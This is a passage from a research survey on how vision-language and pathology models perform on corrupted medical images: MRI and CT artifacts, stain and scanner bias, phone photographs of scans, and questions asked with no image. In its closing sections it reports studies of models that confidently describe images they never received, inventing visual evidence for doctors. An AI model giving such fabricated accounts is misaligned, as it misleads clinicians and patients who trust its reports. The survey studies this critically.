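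Models with meaningful accuracy on clean images lost some of it when the images were corrupted. MedCLIP, the most accurate of the four on clean OCT scans, lost 7.4 points on corrupted ones. A version of BiomedCLIP that Imam and colleagues had fine-tuned on clean medical images fell from 67.7% to 48.2% on the same scans. On a companion set of low-resolution chest X-rays, MedCLIP dropped from 80.1% to 52.8% under Gaussian noise and to 48.5% under motion blur. Changes in brightness lowered its accuracy by less than two points.

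### Folded, striped and grainy scans

Xu and colleagues made fewer artifacts but chose ones specific to each type of scanner: low dose and sparse view for CT, motion for X-rays, and motion, banding and aliasing for MRI. Banding is a pattern of stripes caused by radio interference. Aliasing occurs when the scanned area is too small for the body part, so anatomy beyond one edge appears on top of the rest.

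The table gives accuracy on closed-ended questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, for the most damaging MRI artifact and for sparse-view CT.

| Model | MRI, clean | MRI, aliasing | CT, clean | CT, sparse view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 80.3 | 54.1 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 74.6 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 77.1 | 59.8 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.1 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 59.9 |
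| Lingshu-7B | 91.8 | 56.6 | 78.6 | 77.1 |

With aliasing, all five models score between 54% and 60%, although their scores without it were as much as 17 points apart. Lingshu-7B, a medical model trained on SLAKE, loses 35 points and its entire advantage. Closed-ended questions often have only two possible answers, so a score in the fifties may be roughly what a model gets from the question alone. There is no blank-image or no-image condition to confirm this. Each MRI score is based on only about 120 questions and has a standard error of around four points, so the ranking of the models under aliasing is not meaningful.

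Aliasing may do so much harm because, unlike grain or stripes, it adds real anatomy in the wrong place, such as a folded-over piece of skull. Ordinary patient motion lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the same questions by only 6.6 points, and banding lowered it by 1.6.

Sparse view seems to have hardly affected GPT-5-Mini or Lingshu-7B, except on open-ended questions, where their answers got worse. Xu and colleagues scored these answers with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference. GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 49.2 to 42.8, and Lingshu-7B's from 75.1 to 59.8. Naming an abnormality in your own words requires seeing more of the image than answering a yes/no question about which organ it shows, which is easy despite the stripes.

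They repeated the test for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with OmniMed questions, which have four options, so that the lead over guessing is easier to judge:

| Artifact | Clean | Damaged | Share of the lead over 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, motion | 73.6 | 68.7 | 10% |
| MRI, banding | 73.6 | 69.3 | 9% |
| MRI, aliasing | 73.6 | 48.8 | 51% |
| CT, low dose | 54.7 | 43.1 | 39% |
| CT, sparse view | 54.7 | 47.8 | 23% |
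| X-ray, movement | 78.4 | 72.2 | 11% |

Aliasing again did the most damage, but the order of the two CT artifacts reversed. On SLAKE, sparse view lowered the model's score by 13.6 points and low dose by 7.6, while on OmniMed low dose lowered it by 11.6 and sparse view by 6.9. A ranking of artifacts from one question set may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and the same scanner faults.

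### Tests of newer models

Liu and colleagues' MedQ-Deg, from March 2026, covers the most models, with 40, including GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has 24,894 questions, 18 kinds of damage and seven kinds of image. Accuracy fell as severity rose, with large differences between models, tasks and artifacts, so the problem persists in newer models. The radiologists who set the severity levels judged that diagnosis was still possible even at the highest one.

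To address a weakness of the tests above, radiologists removed questions that a reader could answer from the text alone and images in which the damage had destroyed the evidence. Together these made up about 8.3% of the generated pairs. The remaining questions should still require the image, and their original answers should still be correct. But a model might be able to guess the answer even when a radiologist judged that the question needs its image, and running the models without images would be a better check.

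Liu, Ning and colleagues also report that models stay confident as their accuracy falls. They measure confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

- confidence = 1 − H ÷ log K

H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they all agree, and K is the number of options. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even split between two options gives 0.5. Their "calibration shift" is average confidence minus accuracy. A model that ignores every image and always picks option A would get a confidence of 1 by this measure. The finding therefore shows that models keep giving consistent answers when they are wrong, but not that they would report high confidence if a doctor asked.

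*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) reuses MediMeta-C's damaged images to test whether VLMs can judge image quality. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and three other models to tell two types of brain tumour apart using MRI scans from 90 patients. They changed the order of the slices but did not damage the individual images.

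Their results still matter for artifact tests. Reversing the slices keeps every pixel and all the anatomy, yet GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of MRI scan and 14.4% on another. MedGemma-27B changed its answer for 23.9% and 48.9%. Khoramfar and colleagues had set the models to minimize random variation, so chance should explain little of this. Some of the answers that change when a scan is noisy or blurred would probably also change after a harmless edit, and a test needs a harmless control to measure how many.

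## Stain variation, blur and slide artifacts in pathology

Before a pathology slide is imaged, laboratory staff cut the tissue, dye it and mount it on glass. Each step can damage the slide, and each hospital does the steps slightly differently. As a result, some slides have local faults such as folds or blurred patches, and every slide's overall appearance reflects the hospital that made it. Most research concerns these differences in slide appearance between hospitals, and it tests image encoders far more often than models that answer in words.

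### From tissue to tiles

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Formalin stops decay, then wax makes the tissue firm enough to cut | Decay before fixing, shrinkage |
| Cutting | A blade shaves off a section a few micrometres thick | Folds, tears, uneven thickness |
| Staining | Hematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink | Pale, dark or patchy colour |
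| Covering | A technician seals the section under thin glass | Air bubbles, dust, and later a pathologist's pen marks |
| Scanning | A microscope camera photographs the slide piece by piece | Focus blur, the scanner's own colour balance |
| Saving and tiling | Software compresses the image and cuts it into small squares | Lost fine detail, structures split between tiles |

A fold or bubble spoils only the tiles it covers, while a weak batch of eosin or a new scanner changes every tile on the slide. Researchers call such systematic differences batch effects. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) attributes them to tissue preparation, cutting, staining and scanning.

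### How the amount of stain changes the colour

Stains work by absorbing light, and optical density (OD) measures how much they absorb:

- OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

I₀ is the light that passes through clear glass, and I is the light that passes through the tissue. At an OD of 1, a tenth of the light gets through, and at an OD of 2, a hundredth. The optical densities of the stains add up, so a pixel's OD in each colour channel is roughly the amount of hematoxylin times its absorption in that channel, plus the amount of eosin times its absorption. Commonly used absorption values for red, green and blue are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 for hematoxylin, and 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11 for eosin.

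A pixel with 0.6 units of hematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin has an optical density in red of 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.411. This means 39% of the red light gets through, which gives a red value of 99 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows how the colour changes with the amount of stain.

| Change | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 49 | 158 |
| 50% more hematoxylin | 63 | 30 | 130 |
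| 50% more eosin | 97 | 35 | 152 |
| A fold (two layers of tissue) | 38 | 9 | 98 |

Extra hematoxylin makes a pixel much darker, and a tissue fold makes it nearly black in the green channel. This darkening can be mistaken for cancer, because unusually dark nuclei are one of its signs. A pathologist can see that the whole slide is dark and allow for it, but a model that sees only one tile can't compare it with the rest of the slide.

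Stain normalization programs use the same arithmetic in reverse. The Macenko method, for example, estimates how much of each stain a pixel contains and rescales the amounts to match a reference slide. Cui and colleagues simulate stain variation more simply, by changing hue, saturation and brightness. This can produce colours that no mixture of the two stains would.

### Damaged slides and models that answer questions

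There is little direct evidence on how image damage affects pathology chat models. The clearest test is a blur experiment in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces the PathBind benchmark. The researchers applied increasing blur to images from PathMMU, a large set of multiple-choice pathology questions. Several models remained relatively stable under moderate or even strong blur, and the researchers conclude that these models are not very sensitive to fine microscopic detail.

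The questions may also be answerable without fine detail. Blur hides the texture of a nucleus long before it hides the shape of a gland, so a model could recognize the tissue from a blurred image and answer correctly. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how much the right image contributes to accuracy. The same team measured this by replacing the image with one from another question. The table gives accuracy in percent on a small PathMMU test set, where random guessing scores 23.4%.

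| Model | Right image | Wrong image | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.0 | 34.0 | 8.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 57.5 | 42.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 34.5 | 17.1 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.1 | 44.6 | 18.5 |

The score of PathGen-LLaVA, a pathology model, could fall by only 5.2 points, so a stable score under blur would be weaker evidence of robustness for it than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Patho-R1-7B.

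Pathology-trained models also kept most of their advantage when given the wrong image. Patho-R1-7B, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, beat that model by 11.5 points with the right image and by 10.1 with the wrong one. PathGen-LLaVA beat LLaVA-1.5-13B by 26.3 and 24.3 points, respectively. The training seems to have taught these models a lot about which answers are likely and much less about reading the image. A higher score is therefore no reason to expect a pathology model to handle a bad slide better or worse.

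The first table lists other faults besides blur, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of folds, bubbles or pen marks on Quilt-LLaVA, PathChat or their successors. Broader medical benchmarks don't necessarily fill this gap. The one by Imam and colleagues, for example, includes microscope images of blood cells but no tissue slides.

Stain variation can also change the correct answer to a question. PathBind includes 250 questions about staining, such as how strongly cells have taken up a dye, and a paler stain would affect those answers. Questions about the organ or the shape of the glands are safer because their answers don't depend on the dye.

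A test would also need harmless controls, as the reordered MRI slices showed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) finds that whole-slide models give unstable answers when the question is only reworded. An earlier benchmark, *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), misspelled the text given to models that match images to descriptions. On breast cancer images, swapping letters lowered one model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from 75% to 40%, while replacing letters raised another's from 52% to 74%.

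### What encoders record about the hospital

The evidence on encoders is much stronger. A pathology encoder, often called a foundation model, maps each image tile to a vector, and tiles it treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. Ideally, a tumour tile from one hospital would lie closest to tumour tiles from other hospitals, but it often lies closer to healthy tissue from its own hospital.

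de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to measure this. As *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) describes it, a tester takes a tile's nearest neighbours, say 25 of them, and divides the number that share its tissue class by the number that share its hospital. If 15 share the class and 20 share the hospital, the index is 0.75, and the hospital matters more than the tissue.

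All ten encoders in the original study strongly represented which hospital an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only one of them, Virchow2, scored above 1.0, and for nine of the ten, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. When classifiers built on the encoders mistook one cancer for another, it was specifically because they confused the image with others from the same hospital.

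*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB as a larger benchmark built around the index, with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. Its scores for 20 encoders ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, and 0.877 is a fairly good result rather than a sign that the hospital dominates. Combining stain normalization with a correction of the vectors did not remove the loss of accuracy across hospitals. Fine-tuning the encoders may work better. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised every encoder's index, by 0.048 to 0.366, with little loss of information about the tissue.

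Information about the source hospital in an encoder's vectors can be harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* by training simple classifiers on encoders' vectors for lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. In the extreme version, all 3,200 normal training tiles came from Radboud and all 3,200 tumour tiles came from Utrecht, and the test reversed this pairing.

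Without stain normalization, the AUROC for separating tumour tiles from normal ones fell to nearly zero, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers had learned to recognize the hospital, so they almost always ranked normal tiles above tumour tiles. The same encoders did well with balanced training data. Normalization helped in the extreme case but did not solve the problem. Real training data are rarely split so completely by hospital, though a specialist centre that receives most of the advanced cancers would bring them closer to such a split.

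Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always reduce its performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, which works like BiomedCLIP, with the descriptions "tumor patch" and "normal patch". Their reference was three hospitals that share a type of scanner, and they compared it with two hospitals that use different scanners. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first new hospital. It rose slightly at the second, by 0.03 to 0.05, although by one measure the images there differed from the reference about twice as much as those from the first. The size of a visible difference therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it reduces performance.

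Guan and Zhou split each new hospital's tiles into 20 batches, and the results barely varied between batches. But the batches come from only two hospitals, which differ in staining and patients as well as scanners, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to the scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) isolates the scanner's effect better by using a dataset with several scanners, and it also finds scanner bias.

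### Does the bias reach the answers?

A language model receives a slide only as the encoder's vectors. Suppose a cancer centre stains its slides dark and contributes mostly advanced tumours to the training data, so its reports usually contain the words "high grade". During training, the language model can lower its error by associating the vectors' dark-stain component with those words. It may then call a low-grade tumour from another dark-staining laboratory high grade and describe features to match. A fluent explanation would make this mistake harder to catch than a wrong number from a classifier.

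Researchers have shown that classifiers can use a slide's source hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but apparently no one has shown this in the written diagnoses of a pathology chat model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* that a simple classifier can identify the source hospital from the slide features of CONCH, a widely used pathology encoder, so a chat model built on such features could take the same shortcut. Their training method compares pairs of slides from the same hospital with opposite findings, so the model can't use the hospital to tell them apart. This guards against the shortcut but doesn't measure how often existing models take it.

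The closest evidence comes from general-purpose models. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, showed each model a reference tile and two candidates. One candidate had the same tissue class as the reference but came from another hospital, and the other came from the same hospital but had a different tissue class. The prompt told the model to pick the biologically similar candidate and ignore staining. Guessing scores 50%, and a model that matches tiles by the appearance of a hospital's slides scores less.

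The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three models on three sets of cancer slides, first for each model's encoder alone and then for the whole model. The encoders were tested by comparing distances between vectors.

| Model | CAMELYON16 | TCGA | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 56 → 68 | 41 → 59 | 33 → 57 |
| GLM-4.6V | 58 → 61 | 40 → 47 | 48 → 50 |
| Gemma 3 | 60 → 56 | 39 → 53 | 55 → 56 |

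The whole model did better in eight of nine comparisons, so a language model built on a biased encoder does not necessarily have the same bias. The five specialized pathology encoders scored between 18% and 44% on TCGA, while Qwen3.5 reached 59%.

That advantage is smaller than it looks. Random guessing would also have beaten every pathology encoder on TCGA, so a model can score much higher than they did just by being wrong less consistently. On TIGER, where the misleading tile came from the same slide as the reference, all six language-based models scored between 35% and 46%. They also tended to choose the tile from the same slide, though less often than the pathology encoders, which scored 19% to 23%. The language-based models were also told to ignore the stain when comparing tissue, which is an easier task than diagnosing a single slide without that instruction.

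The paper attributes the encoders' failure to a fault in how developers train them, because encoders trained on more tiles did no better. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five pathology encoders. Across the 20 encoders in PathoROB, by contrast, robustness increased with the amount of training data, with a correlation of 0.69.

A direct test would be to stain or scan the same tissue in two ways, ask a chat model the same question about both images, and count how often the answers differ. PLISM, a collection that researchers use to test encoders, already contains suitable images.

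### What a tile or thumbnail leaves out

A tissue section of 20 by 15 millimetres, scanned at half a micrometre per pixel, produces an image of 40,000 by 30,000 pixels. Those 1.2 billion pixels fill about 18,000 tiles of 256 by 256, far more than most general-purpose models can take in, so the user has to select some tiles or shrink the image.

One tile, 0.13 millimetres across, shows the nuclei clearly but not whether the tumour has reached the edge of the specimen. In a thumbnail of the whole slide 1,024 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 20 micrometres, more than the width of a typical nucleus. A tumour deposit 0.2 millimetres across is only 10 pixels wide. For questions about cells, the thumbnail is worse than most out-of-focus images, but a corruption test would count it as clean.

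Using only some of a slide's tiles may leave out the tumour, and it makes local faults matter more. A bubble that covers 20 of 18,000 tiles is harmless to a model that processes them all, but it can obscure the finding when a model receives only a few.

*Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) reports that ANTONI-α, a model that reads the whole slide at full resolution, outperformed MedGemma, and attributes this to the detail lost in thumbnails. The developers also trained the model on questions about pathology slides and found that the amount of this training mattered, so resolution can't explain all of its advantage.

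In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models either a whole lymph node slide or just the region that experts had marked as tumour. Most gave the same answer for both, and for a blank image, which suggests that they weren't using the detail in the slides. If their only problem had been finding a small tumour in a large slide, the marked region should have helped a lot.

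Even a full slide can lack information that the reference answer depends on. Pathology reports describe a whole specimen, often from several slides and stains, while the model's input is a single section. If the report records a tumour growing into a blood vessel that is on another slide, an answer that no such growth is visible would be correct for the model's slide but marked wrong.

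## Phone photographs of medical scans given to chatbots

Hospitals store scans in DICOM files, a medical format that keeps far more shades of grey than an ordinary screen can show. A patient who wants a chatbot's opinion may have only a printed film or a clinic's monitor to photograph with a phone. The photograph leaves out part of what the file contains, even if the scan was perfect.

Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy a general chatbot loses when it is given a phone photograph of a scan instead of the original file. Researchers have made this comparison for specialist networks, which lost little accuracy when the photographs were taken carefully.

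### Who photographs scans

Doctors photographed scans for each other long before chatbots could read images. In *Image and Diagnosis Quality of X-Ray Image Transmission via Cell Phone Camera* (2012), Goost, Witten and colleagues photographed 100 X-rays with a Nokia phone and sent them to five specialists by email and by MMS. The MMS versions were too poor to assess. According to *CheXpedition* (2020), doctors in some parts of the world were sharing such photographs over WhatsApp. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, finds that the practice is popular even though the recipient can't adjust the image. In one study it covers, most participants missed a hip fracture on a phone, even after enlarging the picture.

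Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invites users to upload their medical records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* reports that Anthropic's Claude can connect to some users' records. Such a connection could make photographing a scan unnecessary if it passed on the original images. It is unknown how many people photograph a scan instead.

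### How 4,096 levels become 256

CT values are in Hounsfield units, where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. A 12-bit file can store 4,096 values, for example every whole number from −1,024 to 3,071. An ordinary screen or JPEG has 256 levels of grey (8 bits).

Spreading the 4,096 values evenly over 256 levels puts 16 units into each level. If brain tissue measures 35 and fresh blood 65, they end up about two levels apart, a difference that the noise in a phone photograph could easily hide. Radiologists therefore choose a window, which is a narrower range of values to spread over the 256 levels:

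- grey level = 255 × (value − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

Everything below the lower limit is black and everything above the upper limit is white. The table shows how many grey levels separate two pairs of tissues in some typical windows. The second pair is healthy lung at −850 and lung with a faint haze, as in some infections, at −700.

| Window | Range shown | Brain tissue and blood | Healthy and hazy lung |
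|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −1,024 to 3,071 | 2 | 9 |
| Brain | 0 to 80 | 96 | 0 |
| Lung | −1,350 to 150 | 5 | 26 |
| Bone | −500 to 1,500 | 4 | 0 |

In the brain window, bleeding is obvious and all lung tissue is the same black. A radiologist with the file can switch windows to see the lungs, but brightening a photograph only turns the uniform black into a uniform grey. So whoever photographs the screen also determines which window the chatbot gets, probably without knowing it.

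Robustness tests on finished images don't reproduce the effect of window choice. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), for example, includes a "window-level shift" that modestly changes contrast and mid-grey brightness. The shift can make tissues look more or less alike, but it can't restore a difference that the original window removed.

Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, printed X-rays with a 14-bit printer and photographed the films with a 24-bit phone. Despite its higher bit count, the phone can record only 256 greys, while the printer can produce 16,384. The phone's 24 bits cover three colours at 8 bits each, and a pure grey has the same value in all three.

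### Glare, tilt and lost detail

Human readers find diagnosis easier on some monitors than on others. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, five readers rated how easy it was to make a diagnosis on three monitors. For CT, the average rating ranged from 7.6 on the worst monitor to 9.8 on the best. These ratings are opinions about ease and don't measure accuracy, but a phone photograph captures the scan as it appears on whichever monitor is available.

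In *CheXphoto*, Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) simulated three of the faults that a camera adds when it photographs a chest X-ray. They simulated glare with a round white patch, which could be mistaken for fluid or infection on an X-ray. They drew warped, half-transparent lines to imitate moiré, the false stripes that appear when a camera photographs a screen. They simulated tilt by moving each corner of the image towards the centre by up to 5%.

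Much of the fine detail is lost too. Suppose a chest X-ray covers 43 centimetres with 3,000 pixels, or 0.14 millimetres each. If it fills the height of a monitor 1,080 pixels high, each pixel covers 0.4 millimetres. A 12-megapixel phone has more pixels than the monitor, but they can't recover the lost detail. In the tests in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, images had at most 896 pixels on their long side for Gemma-3 and 1,280 for Qwen3-VL. Consumer chatbots may have other limits. At 896 pixels, an X-ray that fills 60% of the long side gets about 540 pixels, each covering 0.8 millimetres, and a hairline fracture could disappear. JPEG compression then discards some of the remaining detail.

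Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity as traces on a grid, and the diagnosis depends on the shapes and spacing of those traces. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) tests a program that turns pictures of ECGs back into signals. On clean scans, the recovered signals had a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.34 decibels, so the signal was about 5.4 times as strong as the error. On phone photographs of clean paper, the ratio was 1.05 decibels, or about 1.3 times. Part of that drop comes from small time shifts in the recovered traces, which lower the score even when the shape is right. Photographs of stained paper scored higher, at 2.03 decibels, so the stains can't have been the main problem.

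Some of the damage is reversible. In *Artificial Intelligence System for Detection and Screening of Cardiac Abnormalities* (2023), a specialist network's F1 score on phone photographs of ECGs rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 after the researchers cropped each picture to the traces and straightened it. The photographs evidently still contained the information, but the network couldn't use it at an angle. (A perfect score also suggests that the test was fairly easy.)

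### One picture from a stack of slices

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and a photograph usually shows only one. If a head CT has 30 slices, each 5 millimetres thick, a bleed 15 millimetres tall appears on about three of them, so a photograph of a randomly chosen slice would miss it nine times out of ten. The chatbot could then correctly answer that it sees no bleeding in the photograph even though the patient has a bleed.

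Chatbot studies usually avoid this problem by choosing the slices in advance. *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage from Computed Tomography Images* gave ChatGPT-4o five consecutive slices per patient and, for patients with a bleed, used the five that showed it best. The researchers converted the DICOM files to JPEG, cropped away everything outside the brain, and had radiologists check that no image was rotated or mirrored. These steps make sense for testing whether the model can recognize blood, but they include the hardest part of what a patient would have to do. The score therefore probably overstates how well the model would do for someone who photographs whatever slice is on the screen.

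### What photography costs a specialist network

CheXphoto, a dataset by Phillips and colleagues, was the first large collection of phone photographs of chest X-rays whose originals were also available. An automated setup used a Nokia phone on a tripod to photograph 10,507 X-rays displayed on a monitor. The team changed the room, the lighting, the blinds and the screen finish between batches. A physician also took 1,000 photographs by hand with an iPhone 8, varying the angle and distance. The test set has handheld photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

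In *CheXphotogenic*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) ran eight networks from a public competition on both versions of the test set, without retraining them. The average AUROC fell only from 0.871 on the originals to 0.856 on the photographs. The average Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, fell from 0.588 to 0.560, close to the radiologists' 0.568. (The paper's text gives this drop as 0.036 and its table as 0.029.) All eight networks did significantly worse on photographs, most often at detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. *CheXpedition* had found an even smaller difference, with an AUROC of 0.924 on originals and 0.916 on photographs.

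However, the physician took good photographs, with the X-ray centred and both lungs fully in view. A careless photographer might cut off the lower corners of the chest, where fluid tends to collect.

Codlin and colleagues tested a commercial product, DeepTek's Genki, on X-rays of 1,466 adults screened for tuberculosis in Ho Chi Minh City. They photographed the printed films on a light box in a dark room, with the phone on a tripod. Genki's AUROC was 0.94 on the original files and 0.92 on the photographs, which is not a significant difference.

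Genki still produced more false alarms from photographs, which could lead a clinic to send more healthy people for sputum tests. With the cut-off set to catch 91.4% of the tuberculosis cases, it correctly cleared 89.3% of the healthy people from their original files but only 81.1% from photographs. That means about 266 false alarms instead of 151 among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis. Photographs also required a higher cut-off (0.230 instead of 0.200) because healthy people's scores tended to be higher on them, so a clinic that kept the old cut-off would get even more false alarms. Even from photographs, Genki outperformed the ten human readers, who worked from the original files, when its cut-off was set to match their sensitivity.

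Phone photographs may hurt chatbots more than they hurt these networks, which were built for chest X-rays and can't refuse or misunderstand a question. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested did only slightly better than guessing on chest X-rays, and a phone photograph could remove much of that lead, as weak artifacts did.

### The comparison missing for chatbots

The nearest chatbot experiment is in *IMCBench* (2026), which simulates conversations between patients and models about medical images. Using a sample of 800, the researchers compared good images with artificially degraded versions of them and varied how well the patient described the symptoms. For articulate patients, degrading the image lowered accuracy by 0.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a good description apparently couldn't make up for a bad image. For inarticulate patients, accuracy was already near 2.6 and had little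 room to fall. Because the degradation was synthetic, the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a real phone camera does.

*Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro two versions of the same ECGs and asked whether each was normal. This design would suit a test of phone photographs, but both versions were computer renderings, made without a phone or paper.

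A paired ECG test might find only a small drop in accuracy, because models already read standard ECGs poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, five models, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, read 13 standard ECGs five times each. Their accuracy ranged from 52.3% to 64.9% overall, and from 20.0% to 41.5% on the ST segment and T wave, where many heart attacks show up. Their heart-rate estimates, which require little more than counting, were off by an average of 15 to 47 beats per minute, depending on the model. Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the models, but a model can clearly misread a photographed ECG for reasons other than the photograph.

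For skin conditions, an ordinary photograph is usually the original image, so the useful comparison is between a patient's snapshot and a clinic's photograph of the same spot. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on patients' photographs alone, with and without information the patients had supplied. It can therefore measure how much that information helps, but not how much a better photograph would. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) showed ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 656 photographs four times each, but varied the skin type stated in the prompt rather than the photograph. The same design with a patient's and a clinic's photograph of each spot would measure how much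 the better photograph helps.

Images for a paired test already exist for X-rays and ECGs. CheXphoto includes 1,000 iPhone photographs of X-rays with matching originals. *ECG-Image-Database* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024) provides 1,977 ECGs as clean images, scans and photographs, some of them on paper that the team had soaked, stained or left to go mouldy.

If photography turned 8% of a chatbot's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by four percentage points. With 200 pairs of originals and photographs, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, too large to be sure of the loss. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 1.1. A second photograph of each X-ray would show how often answers change between photographs of the same image. The chatbot may also have been trained on the public originals, which would make photography look more harmful than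 it is.

Testers would also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reported that GPT-4V declined 120 times to answer questions from a radiology exam, mostly when the question included an image. Current models may refuse much less, but if one still refused hospital files more often than phone photographs of them, counting refusals as wrong answers would make it seem more accurate on the photographs.

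## Answers given without any image

If a photograph of a scan fails to upload, the chatbot receives only the question. Many VLMs answer anyway, often correctly. This does not establish whether they also ignore images they do receive, which is harder to test.

### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader would combine a question with an image:

- p(answer | question, image) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(image | answer, question)

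The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely the answer is before seeing the image. The second is the evidence, which is how likely this image would be if the answer were true. The sign ∝ means the products still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and 30% of such X-rays do. A clear image shows pale lower corners, which are 20 times as likely with fluid as without it. The products are 0.3 × 20 = 6 for "yes" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "no", so the probability of fluid is 6 ÷ 6.7, or about 90%. If the file arrives as uniform grey, which is equally likely with or without fluid, the probability stays at 30% and the best answer is "no". If blur only reduces that ratio from 20 to 2, the probability is 46% and the best answer is still "no".

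When an image is ruined, the model gives the most common answer rather than a random one. If 30 of 100 patients have fluid, the model answers "no fluid" every time, which is right for 70 patients and misses the other 30.

A model can use base rates honestly by replying that it received no readable image and that most X-rays like this show no fluid. If it instead replies that the lower corners of the lungs look sharp, its accuracy is the same, but it gives the doctor false evidence. Suppose she had estimated a 30% chance of fluid and considers sharp corners ten times as likely without fluid as with it. She might then lower her estimate to 4%, even though the real probability is still 30%.

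*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, attributes answers given without an image to training. A model that ignores every image but knows the base rates has a higher training loss than a perfect reader only by the amount of information the image adds to the question. That is at most 0.88 bits for the fluid question. For a yes/no question with the same answer 99% of the time, it is at most 0.08 bits, so the model gains little by learning to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer in those cases.

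### The Mirage study

Asadi and colleagues posted their Mirage study as a preprint in March 2026. They use "mirage" for a reply that describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions with no images. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. GPT-5 judged the replies:

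- mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

All the frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about images they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1, taken from the paper's chart. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90% to 100% for most models.

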